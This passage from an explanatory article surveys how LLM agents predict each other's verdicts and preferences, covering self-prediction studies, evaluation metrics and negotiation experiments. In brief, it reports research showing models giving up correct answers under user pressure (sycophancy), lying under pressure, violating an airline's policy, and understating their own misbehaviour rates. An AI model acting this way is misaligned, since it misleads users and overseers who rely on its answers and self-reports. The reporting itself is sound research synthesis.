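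In another test, Saxena and colleagues gave the models correct tables of the characters' mental states and asked questions from DynToM, a collection about how such states relate to each other and change over several scenes. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 42.2% with the tables and 35.7% without them, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.0% with them and 19.7% without. Providing the tables resembles giving a predictor its colleague's true memory, and it helped only a little. The largest model they tested, GPT-oss-20B, is far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and they leave open whether the leading models have the same gap.

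SimpleToM's judgement question is close to a verdict prediction, but it asks for the model's own opinion of what Mary did, whereas a verdict prediction would ask what Mary thinks of the plan to buy the can. Both require the model to evaluate an action using someone else's information instead of its own. An Executor that failed as GPT-4o did would correctly report that the Diagnoser has no record of the failed fetch, but still predict a 2.

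### Asking for a score, a ranking or acceptance

How hard a verdict is to predict also depends on its form. Suppose the Diagnoser scores three plans, the system accepts any plan with at least a 3, and two predictors try to guess the scores. (The numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Diagnoser's score | First prediction | Second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the report from the publisher's site | 4 | 3 | 4 |
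| Look for a copy in a university archive | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Answer from a summary of the report | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first prediction ranks the plans correctly but gets every score wrong and wrongly has the Diagnoser rejecting the archive plan. The second gets two of the three scores and all three acceptances right but ranks the wrong plan first.

To predict a ranking, an agent needs to know what its colleague prefers but not how strict it is, because a colleague that scores every plan one point higher than the predictor would still puts them in the same order. To predict a score, the agent also needs to know how strict the colleague is. Acceptance is easy to predict for plans far from the threshold, but for plans close to it, a small error about strictness can make the prediction wrong.

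A ranking doesn't show whether even the best plan is good enough. A colleague who scores nine plans on a five-point scale must also give some of them the same score, so a full ranking would force the predictor to invent differences between those plans.

### What models predict about themselves

A model that predicts its own behaviour has the same standards and habits as its target, so this should be the easiest case. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this case with nine evaluations of behaviour, including demographic bias, lying under pressure, and an airline agent's violations of company policy. They divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each one. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

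The study had twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways of predicting the rates. Their main measure was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the predictions don't help identify which conditions have higher rates. They chose the settings for each method on one part of the data and reported results on another. The table shows the average correlations for nine of the methods.

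| Information used | Subject of the question | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | the model itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Descriptions of two situations, forced choice | the model itself | 0.22 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | the model itself | 0.19 |
| The same rates, read by an outside analyst | the model | 0.28 |
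| The exact test items | the model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | other models, each about itself, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | no question asked | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. With the exact items, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance. Each model's answers also correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly answer from a general picture of how AI assistants behave, which they probably learned from text about them. The three frontier models' reports about themselves were not detectably better than those of the smaller models, but the uncertainty is wide enough that they could be somewhat better.

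The highest correlation comes from measuring other models' behaviour in the same conditions, which an agent usually can't do mid-task. That correlation was 0.83 for accuracy by exam subject, where models mostly do badly on the same subjects, but −0.09 for violations of the airline's policy, where they differ much more. So a general picture of AI agents can provide much of what an agent needs to predict a typical colleague, but it can be useless for predicting an unusual one.

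The outside analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which read the model's measured rates and predicted the remaining ones better than the model itself did. This may be because Claude Sonnet 4 is better at reading such data, so in a follow-up each of the six smaller models read all six histories. They did no better with their own history (0.24) than with another model's (0.25), so the useful information was in the history itself.

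When the models had only descriptions, forced choices between two situations worked much better than stated rates, at 0.22 against 0.04. One reason is that models asked how often they would misbehave often answered 0% for every condition, which gives no ranking. Once they saw the exact items, the two formats did about equally well, at 0.22 and 0.24. A low score for a plan rarely embarrasses anyone, so forced choices may improve on scores less for verdicts than they did for descriptions of misbehaviour.

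Correlation is unaffected by errors that shift every prediction by the same amount, just as a ranking is unaffected by strictness. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Asking about other models by name could produce similar errors. On a test of misuse under pressure, the smaller models denied that any of the named models would ever misbehave. An agent might likewise predict that every colleague will reject a plan that breaks a rule, whether or not they would.

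### Whether a model has privileged access to its own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported that models can predict their own behavior better than other models can, at least after finetuning (further training on chosen examples). They asked models about hypothetical responses. For example, a model might see the start of a number sequence and have to say whether the next number it would give is even or odd, without first writing the number.

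*Looking Inward* trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same kind of examples, also about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%. Without the training, however, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would.

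Binder and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection, meaning that a model can draw on its own internal states as well as its training data. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the objection that two models trained on different data or with different learning tendencies may each be better at predicting themselves without any introspection. Which explanation is right hardly matters for predicting another agent that runs on the same model, because two copies share their internal workings as well as their training.

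The advantage disappeared when the models predicted whether they would change an answer after the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama scored 74.5% when predicting itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama. The models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Training them to predict themselves did not clearly help them coordinate with copies of themselves.

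Blandfort and Pawar tried similar training on four models. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in their training examples, but the skill did not transfer broadly, and the training also changed how the models behaved. Blandfort and Pawar's explanation is that a model can learn to report a property of its next response because it may compute that property while processing the prompt, whereas no single computation contains how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. This would reconcile the results of the two studies.

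If the Diagnoser scores a plan immediately, an Executor on the same model might learn to predict the score, because it resembles the short responses in Binder and colleagues' tests. If the Diagnoser first writes a page of reasoning, the score depends on a long response, which the models in those tests could not predict well.

A model's internal states may already contain some information about its eventual answer before it starts reasoning. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, recorded before it wrote anything. When a classifier was confident, they used its prediction and skipped the reasoning. This cut computation by 65% on average across 27 datasets and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, though the classifiers did worse when the responses were long. A designer who runs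 the model could read these states, but an agent that only exchanges text with other agents can't.

### Predicting a different model

Blandfort and Pawar also asked the six smaller models to predict each other by name. In one test, the models predicted how accurately a named model would answer questions in different exam subjects. When given only a description, their predictions correlated with the named model's accuracy at 0.15, about the same as when they predicted themselves by name (0.16).

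When the predictors saw the exact questions, the correlation was 0.21 for another model and 0.41 for themselves. That looks like self-knowledge, but the predictions about another model fitted the predictor's own accuracy (0.28) better than the accuracy of the model they were about. Reading a question apparently makes the predictor work on it, and its own success or difficulty then affects what it predicts for anyone. The effect resembles *projection*, which means attributing one's own knowledge or preferences to another agent without evidence that it has them. Between copies of one model it would help, because the predictor's difficulties are also its colleague's. (These results come from the data used to choose settings, and the models' advantage in predicting their own accuracy almost vanished on the data kept aside.)

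A record of the other model's past actions gives the predictor more specific information. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 used their opponents' earlier actions to help predict their next ones, though not how they would judge a plan. Claude, for instance, noticed that GPT-5.2 had bluffed twice and repeatedly acted less aggressively than it had signalled. On a scale where strategic nuclear war counts as 1,000, GPT-5.2's predictions were off by 97 points on average and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 also tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, an error that could be missed by checking only whether it ranked their likely actions correctly.

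### From behaviour rates to verdicts

Most of this evidence is about how often a model does something or a simple property of one response. None of it measures how well one agent predicts another's verdict on a plan, so it applies to the Diagnoser only by analogy.

A role description resembles the descriptions that Blandfort and Pawar gave their models, since both explain a task in general terms without showing results. Adding detail to a description may not help much. In one test with the smaller models, the correlation fell by 0.06 when they added an account of how the evaluation worked. Showing the exact items instead produced correlations 0.24 higher than the detailed description did. The gain from measured histories likewise suggests that an Executor may learn more about the Diagnoser's standards from the Diagnoser's past verdicts than from a longer description of its job.

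But the Executor already has the plan, so it is like a model that has seen the exact items. Blandfort and Pawar gave their models either the items or the history, but not both, so their results don't show how much past verdicts would help a predictor that can read the plan. If they help little, the Executor could ignore the Diagnoser's individual habits and predict how capable AI agents in general would score the plan if they had the Diagnoser's memory.

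The Executor could also misread the Diagnoser's past verdicts. The Diagnoser gave the publisher's site a 4 because it had no memory of the failed fetch, and an Executor that overlooked this might conclude that the Diagnoser is lenient. It would then add a point or two to its next prediction, even if both agents had the same information about the new plan. To learn the Diagnoser's standards from its verdicts, the Executor has to know what the Diagnoser had in memory when it gave each one.

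## Testing whether the predictions are accurate

EPC-AW already computes both predicted and actual scores, so comparing them would need no extra model calls. But the result would be hard to interpret unless the test controlled what the agents can read and included other predictions for comparison.

### A test procedure

A tester who controls the scaffolding could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the private memories. In a running system they change every round, so the tester saves a copy of each one and uses only the copies.
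2. Freeze the shared record, as Li and colleagues did with their negotiation transcripts, so that no agent learns anything new during the test.
3. Ask each agent for its own verdict on every plan, and ask for its predictions of the others' verdicts in separate calls.
4. Repeat the calls to find out how much the verdicts vary on their own.
5. Score the predictions against the verdicts.

The calls need to be separate because a model that has just written down its own score may predict a similar one for a colleague. The form of the question can also affect measured accuracy. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Mixtral 8x7B predicted 96.7% of the moves correctly when the software read its prediction from the probabilities it gave to each move, but 59.6% when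 it had to answer a question in words. A tester who changes the form of the question halfway through could mistake a difference like this for a change in ability.

Repeating a call with the randomness turned off will mostly return the same score, even if a trivial change to the prompt would have produced a different one. It is more informative to repeat it with the plans in a different order. Suppose the Planner then gives a plan a 3 in two runs out of three and a 4 in the other. The best single prediction is 3, and it is still wrong by a third of a point on average. No predictor can reliably do better than that. (Blandfort and Pawar make a similar allowance by estimating the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in their measurements.)

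### Five plans and five measures

Suppose the Diagnoser has to predict the Planner's scores for five plans, and the two agents run on different models. The Planner has stored records of some failures that the Diagnoser has not kept, and plans B and E would repeat those failures. The scores in the table are invented.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's actual scores | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | |
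| Diagnoser's predictions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Diagnoser's own scores | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Average of the Diagnoser's and Executor's own scores | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| A constant guess of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Diagnoser's predictions with the Planner's true memory | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |

The *mean absolute error* is the average distance between the predicted and the actual score. For $K$ plans it is

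$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\hat v_{i \to j}(\pi_k) - v_j(\pi_k)\right|.$$

The Diagnoser's predictions are off by 0, 1, 1, 0 and 2 points, an average of 0.8. The average signed error is +0.4, so the Diagnoser overestimates the Planner's scores on average, as one would expect from an agent that doesn't know about the failures.

*Rank correlation* measures how well the predictions put the plans in the right order. The simplest version, due to Kendall, scores each pair of plans 1 if the prediction orders the pair correctly, −1 if it reverses the order, and 0 if it ties them. The correlation is the average score over all pairs. Five plans make ten pairs. The Diagnoser orders six correctly and ties the other four, so its rank correlation is 0.6.

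*Agreement on acceptance* is the share of plans for which the predicted and actual scores fall on the same side of the threshold. *Agreement on the best plan* measures only whether the plan with the highest predicted score is also the colleague's favourite. The results below assume that the system accepts plans that score 3 or more.

| | Rank correlation | Acceptance or rejection correct | Highest score |
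|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoser's predictions | 0.6 | 3 of 5 | A and C |
| Diagnoser's own scores | 0.6 | 3 of 5 | A, C and D |
| Average of two agents' own scores | 0.8 | 5 of 5 | A and C |
| A constant guess of 3 | 0 | 3 of 5 | all five |
| Predictions with true memory | 0.9 | 5 of 5 | C |

The Diagnoser correctly predicts all three acceptances and misses both rejections. Using its own scores as predictions would have given the same result. These predictions would not help an agent avoid proposing plans its colleague will reject, even though their mean error is under a point and they put no pair of plans in the wrong order.

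A high correlation can also hide errors in the individual scores. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compares two ways of getting a model's judgements about a set of stories, one from free sentences and one from labels. When Opus worked in Chinese, its two sets of scores correlated at 0.93 but differed by 0.11 on average. So a tester needs at least one measure of order and one of absolute error.

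If the predictor gives probabilities, the tester can also check their *calibration*. About 70% of the plans given a 70% chance of acceptance should be accepted. Suppose the Diagnoser gives plans A to E acceptance probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. If the tester counts anything above 0.5 as a predicted acceptance, the Diagnoser misses both rejections again. But it was less confident that those two plans would be accepted, and measures that use the probabilities, such as the Brier score, reflect this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, so lower is better. The Diagnoser scores 0.17, while giving every plan a probability of 0.6 would score 0.24.

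That constant forecast would be perfectly calibrated, since the Planner accepts three of the five plans, but it wouldn't help distinguish the accepted plans from the rejected ones. Calibration is worth checking alongside the other measures, but checking it requires far more than five plans. The plans should also come from many rounds, because plans in the same round depend on the same memories. If the Diagnoser has missed one important failure, it may mispredict several of that round's plans.

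### What the predictions have to beat

The simplest baseline is a constant guess. If the Planner gave nearly every plan a 4, an agent could have a very small error by always predicting a 4. The tester should choose the constant using other plans, so that the baseline isn't fitted to the ratings it is tested on. Similarly, when rejections are rare, an agent that always predicts acceptance will usually be right. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of models that judge pairs of responses, uses macro-F1, a score that gives each label equal weight however often it occurs. A constant prediction scored 28.3, and nine of the judges did better.

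The second baseline copies the predictor's own scores. The Diagnoser's predictions have a mean error of 0.8, compared with 1.0 for this baseline. The whole improvement comes from plan D, which the Diagnoser gave a 4 while correctly predicting that the Planner would give it a 3. This is some evidence that the Diagnoser can set its own view aside, but it comes from only one plan. With own-memory substitution, the error would be 1.0 unless the role descriptions made a difference.

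Comparing an agent's verdicts with the average verdicts of the other agents shows how much their judgements have in common. In the example, the Executor remembers the same failures as the Planner and scores the plans 4, 2, 4, 3 and 2. The average of its scores and the Diagnoser's predicts the Planner's scores with an error of 0.7, slightly lower than that of the Diagnoser's predictions. The Diagnoser couldn't have used this average, because it doesn't know the Executor's scores. But a predictor has to beat the average to show that it knows anything about the Planner in particular.

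### The true-memory control

These baselines don't show why a prediction went wrong. The Diagnoser might not know what the Planner remembers, or it might know and still misjudge how the Planner would score the plan. To distinguish these cases, the tester runs a *true-memory control*, which gives the predictor the other agent's actual private memory and asks for the same predictions again.

An ordinary prediction requires an agent to work out what the other agent knows and then judge the plan as it would. The true-memory control tests only the second step. The two prompts of Wilf and colleagues similarly separate these steps.

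In the example, giving the Diagnoser the Planner's true memory reduces the error from 0.8 to 0.2, so most of the original error came from missing information. The remaining error comes from plan E, which the Diagnoser scores 2 and the Planner scores 1. If this difference persists when the test is repeated, the Diagnoser judges repeated failures less harshly than the Planner does. If the predictions had stayed at 4, 3, 4, 3 and 3, the designer would have learned that reconstructing the Planner's memory more accurately would not help until the Diagnoser could use it.

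The tester has to replace the Diagnoser's memory in the prompt with the Planner's, because neither agent judges from both memories in reality. Running the control both ways would show how much a predictor's own knowledge influences its predictions.

The predictions might also improve because any list of past failures in the prompt could make the model more cautious. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) compares agents given an empty record of their experience with each colleague, the correct record, or one with entries swapped between colleagues. A tester could similarly give the Diagnoser a Planner's memory from an unrelated task. If that improved the predictions as much as the true memory did, the content of the memory would not be the reason.

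Even with these precautions, the two sources of error can't be separated exactly, because they can cancel out. A Diagnoser that doesn't know about a failure but generally scores too harshly may get the right number by accident. Giving it the true memory would then make its prediction worse.

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a related control to build tests of cooperation in a simulated household. Each agent has private information, such as which rooms it may enter. Before accepting a task, the researchers run it once with all private information revealed to every agent. If the agents still fail, the cause must be something like navigation or handling objects, and the researchers discard the task. This control tests whether agents can complete a task, so it doesn't show whether one agent could predict another's judgement given the same information.

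### Why similar agents look like good predictors

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that uses five agents to detect fraud, all adapted from the same base model. Fraudsters find a pattern that this model consistently misreads, and all five agents approve the transactions. Any of the agents could have perfectly predicted the others' incorrect verdicts by copying its own, without any understanding of the other agents.

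Using different models reduces this problem but may not remove it. In *PRIMEAPE*, when one of five judge models was wrong about a comparison, another was wrong about the same comparison 69% of the time. On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that people rejected. Those judges compared responses rather than plans, but agents that judge plans could easily make the same mistakes as each other too.

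A tester should therefore report accuracy separately for the plans on which the predictor and its colleague disagree. The Diagnoser accepts plans B and E, but the Planner rejects them, and the Diagnoser predicts neither rejection. Its overall accuracy of 60% comes entirely from plans that both agents accept. If the agents rarely disagree, the tester can write plans that depend on something only one of them remembers. The tester must still count the plans they agree on, because an agent that always predicted disagreement would get a perfect score on the disagreements.

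When two agents run on the same model, the true-memory control may just rerun the colleague's evaluation. An error would then probably come from noise or a difference between the prompts. A perfect result would still confirm that the agent had lacked only the colleague's memory, but it wouldn't show that the agent could predict a colleague built on another model.

### Betting on what the others will do

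Reid and colleagues propose testing agents' models of one another while they work. Before acting, each agent makes an explicit "bet" on what the others will do next, and an outside monitor compares the bets with what happens. An agent that makes larger errors probably understands the others less well.

Reid and colleagues apply the idea to the retailer whose agents ordered too many games consoles and overpriced them. Each agent would first write a one-sentence forecast of what every other agent is about to do. The inventory agent might write that the pricing agent will probably lower prices to create more demand, which would reveal the misunderstanding before any money was spent. The retailer would run this test in many simulated situations based on its past purchase data. It would also test each agent alone, since an agent that reasons badly in general will also make bad forecasts. Reid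 and colleagues propose this as a method for companies to try and don't report any results from it.

For verdicts, the agents could bet with probabilities, which a program can score without having to interpret a sentence. The choice of penalty matters. Suppose an agent believes that a plan has a probability $p$ of acceptance and states a probability $q$. Under the Brier score, its expected penalty is

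$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $q = p$, so the agent does best by stating what it believes. If the penalty were the plain distance between $q$ and the outcome, an agent that believed 0.6 would do best by stating 1. This only matters if the agent responds to the penalty, for example because its prompt explains the rule or because a designer trains it on the results.

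The monitor should also hide the bets until all the verdicts are in. A Planner that reads a forecast of its own score might move its score towards the forecast, making the forecast look more accurate than it was. Unlike the procedure with fixed memories, live betting covers only situations that happen to come up, and it does not show whether an agent lost a bet because it lacked information or because it misjudged its colleague. If the system saves every agent's memory at the time of the bet, the tester can later run the true-memory control on the lost bets.

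### Predicting well, acting well and finishing the task

An agent can predict its colleague correctly and then fail to act on the prediction. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict another agent's behaviour *literal theory of mind*. *Functional theory of mind* is the ability to adapt to the other agent by responding rationally to what it does. They measure it by regret, the reward an agent loses by not playing the best possible response. Over $T$ rounds, with $r_t$ for the agent's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^*$ for the reward of the best response, the regret is

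$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right).$$

In their game of rock, paper, scissors, a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best response is always paper, and choosing at random scores an average of 1 point a round less. The last column of the table shows the regret each player would have had if it had always chosen the best response to its own prediction.

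| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret when acting on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama-2 70B correctly predicted its opponent's moves almost every time but played hardly better than random. Even when Llama-3 70B received the opponent's actual next move, it lost 0.238 points a round, nearly three times as much as the simple learning program. The DeepSeek model, which had been trained to reason, played very well but often failed to predict its opponent's moves.

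These models are old, but Juneja and colleagues also found a gap in 2026. On their harder tasks, seven models including GPT-5.4 correctly answered an average of 45.0% of questions about what their partners knew, and none completed any task in all three runs. This is partly because the harder tasks were generated mainly from examples that current models had failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro did better at acting than at answering, completing the task in 39.2% of runs and correctly answering 27.5% of the questions.

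Predicting a verdict is literal theory of mind in this sense. A Diagnoser that correctly expects the Planner to reject plan E, but recommends it anyway without mentioning the objection, has the literal ability but lacks the functional one. Other studies divide theory of mind differently. *DialToM* (2026) treats inferring a speaker's mental state as literal and forecasting how the conversation will continue as functional, although Riemer and colleagues would count both as literal. Saxena and colleagues also treat predicting behaviour as applied, and they recommend scoring the recognition of a mental state separately from its use. A single average, such as Llama-3.1-8B's 51.5% on SimpleToM, does not show the gap between the two.

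Success on the final task measures the accuracy of the predictions even less directly. The system can fail because a tool breaks or the agents' protocol is badly designed, and *ToMAS* (2026) warns against counting every breakdown between agents as a failure of theory of mind. An accurate prediction can even do harm if the other agent's verdict is wrong and the system acts on that verdict.

Wang and colleagues' results show how misleading the final score could be. On 2Wiki, a set of questions that require combining facts from several sources, their system answered 40.00% correctly with neither plan selection nor the Diagnoser's lessons. Adding plan selection, which uses the predictions, reduced this to 36.83%. Adding the lessons as well raised it to 51.83%. The last two versions predict scores in the same way, so someone judging the predictions by the final answers could conclude either that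 they hurt or that they help a great deal.

*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* separately measures whom an agent consults, how it revises its answer, and whether the answer is right. Remembering past experience with their colleagues changed whom the agents consulted, but the study detected no improvement in their answers, so measuring only the answers would have missed the effect of memory.

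## Results when agents have private preferences

In a negotiation, one agent proposes a package and its partner accepts or rejects it. The partner's decision depends on a table of how many points each outcome is worth to it and on a minimum total, below which it would rather walk away. Both are in the partner's private memory, which the proposer can't see. The tester wrote both, so the tester can check exactly what an agent inferred about them.

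Write $u_{jk}(x)$ for the points that partner $j$ gets from issue $k$ under package $x$, and $d_j$ for its minimum. A partner that only wants to do at least as well as walking away accepts when

$$\sum_k u_{jk}(x) \ge d_j.$$

In an invented example, a supplier's agent can get up to 50 points on price, 30 on delivery and 20 on warranty, and it needs a total of at least 30 to accept a deal. A buyer's agent offers a package worth 10 points to the supplier on price, 30 on delivery and nothing on warranty. The total is 40, so the supplier should accept. A buyer that knew how many points the supplier gives every option but thought its minimum was 53 would predict a rejection. The supplier might also turn down the 40 points because it hopes for more, so even its point values and minimum don't fully determine its decision.

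Designers of negotiation software faced this problem long before language models. According to the review *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a popular solution is to estimate the probability that an opponent will accept any given proposal. An agent can then look for the proposal it prefers among those the opponent is likely to accept. Researchers often judge such a model by how much it improves the agent's results. Most of the language-model studies below also score something other than the predicted verdict, usually the inferred preferences or the final deal.

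### What a transcript reveals about a partner

Li and colleagues built their negotiations from 40 scenarios about job offers and supplier contracts. Each scenario has five issues with five possible settlements each. On one issue both sides want the same outcome, and on another they want opposite outcomes and care about it equally. Two other issues each matter much more to one side than to the other, so the sides can trade them. The fifth matters little to either side. The two sides never have the same top priority.

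Agents from the two model families played each scenario four times. They swapped seats, and their instructions either asked them to be honest about their priorities or allowed them to misrepresent those priorities. This produced 160 negotiations with two seats each. Li and colleagues then used nine versions of a questionnaire for every seat, for a total of 2,880 probes. A single model answered all of them from the frozen transcripts.

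In the basic version, this reader saw the issues, one side's points table and the transcript, then described the other side. It named the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and recognised the issue of shared interest 36.9% of the time. Its estimates of the other side's minimum were off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100.

That last error matters most for predicting verdicts. Li and colleagues set every minimum at 30% of the most that side could get. The negotiating agents knew their own minimum, so an agent that assumed its partner's was the same would have been about right every time. When the questionnaire described the partner as senior, the reader's average estimate rose by 1.10 points and its average error rose by 1.09, which suggests that nearly all its estimates were already too high. An agent relying on such estimates would expect its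 partner to reject packages it would accept, and might concede too much.

The reader's confidence gave little warning of its mistakes. It averaged 0.537 when the top priority was right and 0.520 when it was wrong.

The agents still reached agreement in 96.2% of negotiations, after about six turns on average. This is weak evidence that they understood each other, because the low minimums left many packages that both sides could accept. Li and colleagues compared the deals with packages drawn at random from that set. The agents' deals wasted 20.5% of the available joint value, a little less than the 24.1% for random packages. But they got the best outcome on the issue of shared interest 23.4% of the time, slightly less often than random packages (24.8%).

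### Measuring projection

To test whether the reader was attributing its own preferences to the partner, Li and colleagues gave the transcript to a reader cast as an outsider with its own stake. The outsider's points table was a copy of the partner's in one version and the inverse in another, with the transcript unchanged. Other versions changed the tone of the partner's messages or described the partner as senior or junior.

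| Version of the questionnaire | Partner's top priority correct |
|---|---|
| Reader addressed as the negotiator | 51.2% |
| Reader addressed as an outsider | 53.8% |
| Outsider with the partner's table | 66.6% |
| Outsider with an inverse table | 51.6% |
| Partner's messages reworded to sound assertive | 52.5% |
| Partner's messages reworded to sound accommodating | 47.2% |
| Partner described as senior | 52.8% |
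| Partner described as junior | 52.8% |

Changing only the reader's own table shifted its accuracy by 15 percentage points (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1). Li and colleagues call this projection, because nothing about the partner had changed. Rewording the messages had about a third as large an effect, and the seniority label had no effect on this measure.

The model only partly projected its own preferences onto its partner. A model that simply copied its own table would always have been right when that table matched the partner's, but this one was right two thirds of the time. When its table was the inverse of the partner's, it still did far better than guessing, so the transcript clearly influenced its answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the model falls back on its own preferences when the evidence is inconclusive.

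A predictor that projects its own preferences onto its partner looks more accurate when the two happen to have similar preferences. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar preferences and pairs with opposed ones. Negotiators can gain the most from trading when their priorities differ, and projection gives the wrong answer in those cases.

The first two rows of the table compare two versions of a questionnaire, which one model answered from the same transcripts. The versions differed in how they addressed the reader. Li and colleagues also conclude, because the two rows are so close, that taking part in a negotiation gives no advantage over reading about it, but this comparison can't show what the original negotiators knew.

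### Predicting what the partner believes

The ninth version tested a second-order belief by asking the agent what it thought its partner believed the agent's top priority was. The agent's answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time and the agent's true top priority 68.8% of the time. The partner's reported belief was right only 51.2% of the time.

An agent that assumed it had made its preferences perfectly clear would always name its own top priority, which would match the partner's belief only 51.2% of the time. That assumption therefore doesn't explain the 72.5%. Li and colleagues propose that the agents answer both kinds of question from the conversation, which both sides can read, and that they have no independent representation of the preferences behind it.

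An answer can match both the partner's belief and the truth only when that belief is right. So if all three percentages cover the same negotiations, the reader must have predicted the partner's correct beliefs at least 90% of the time and its mistaken ones about half the time (between 44% and 54%).

The model may also have had an unusual advantage, because the "partner's belief" was the same model's answer to the basic questionnaire for the other seat. It was therefore predicting how it would itself read a transcript it could see, much as one copy of a model can predict another by rerunning its evaluation. Using a second model as the reader would show how much this helped, and Li and colleagues name this as the obvious replication. They also warn that their scenarios are artificial and unusually regular, and that a model's reports about a partner may differ from whatever guides its moves.

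### When agents receive the partner's priorities

If the main difficulty is inferring hidden preferences, giving agents those preferences should help. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had a buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some conditions, an agent's prompt included a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition with both agents on Qwen3-235B, then repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

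A language model extracted each agent's beliefs about the other side from the agent's written reasoning. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the direction the other side preferred. Accuracy passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation for informed buyers and rose more slowly for informed sellers. Because the informed agents had the answers in their prompts, this shows that they could represent preferences they had been given. It doesn't show that agents could discover those preferences themselves, although uninformed agents also did better than chance.

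The table gives the average results. A utility of 0 is as good as walking away, and 1 is an agent's ideal contract.

| Who receives the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer got better deals. The seller showed no gain, and its drop is small enough to be chance. These averages appear to leave out failed negotiations. If each failure counted as 0, the buyer's score would be about the same as its baseline (0.56 against 0.57), and the seller's would be further below its own (0.31 against 0.39).

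The agents did act on what they knew. Sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to hold back on what they thought the seller wanted. But an agent that made a concession usually gained little or nothing on its own priorities in the same offer. The final price depended strongly on the first price anyone proposed and only weakly on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then required the agents to write down before each offer what they would give and what they wanted in return. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not make the deals more efficient.

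Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents could model the other side but couldn't use this strategically. However, the list gave priorities without point values or a minimum, so an agent couldn't use it to work out the least generous offer the other side would accept. Knowing the minimum would hardly have helped in this experiment, because it was the value of the worst feasible contract. Almost any contract was therefore better than none, yet between 12% and 22% of the negotiations in the table failed. The agents must have judged offers on more than whether they were better than no deal.

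### Estimating preferences from offers and conversation

Other methods give the inference to an explicit calculation. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, start with a list of hypotheses about what another party wants. After each round they update the probability of every hypothesis $h$ from the party's latest offer $d$ and what it said, $z$:

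$$P(h \mid d, z) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(z \mid h)\,P(h).$$

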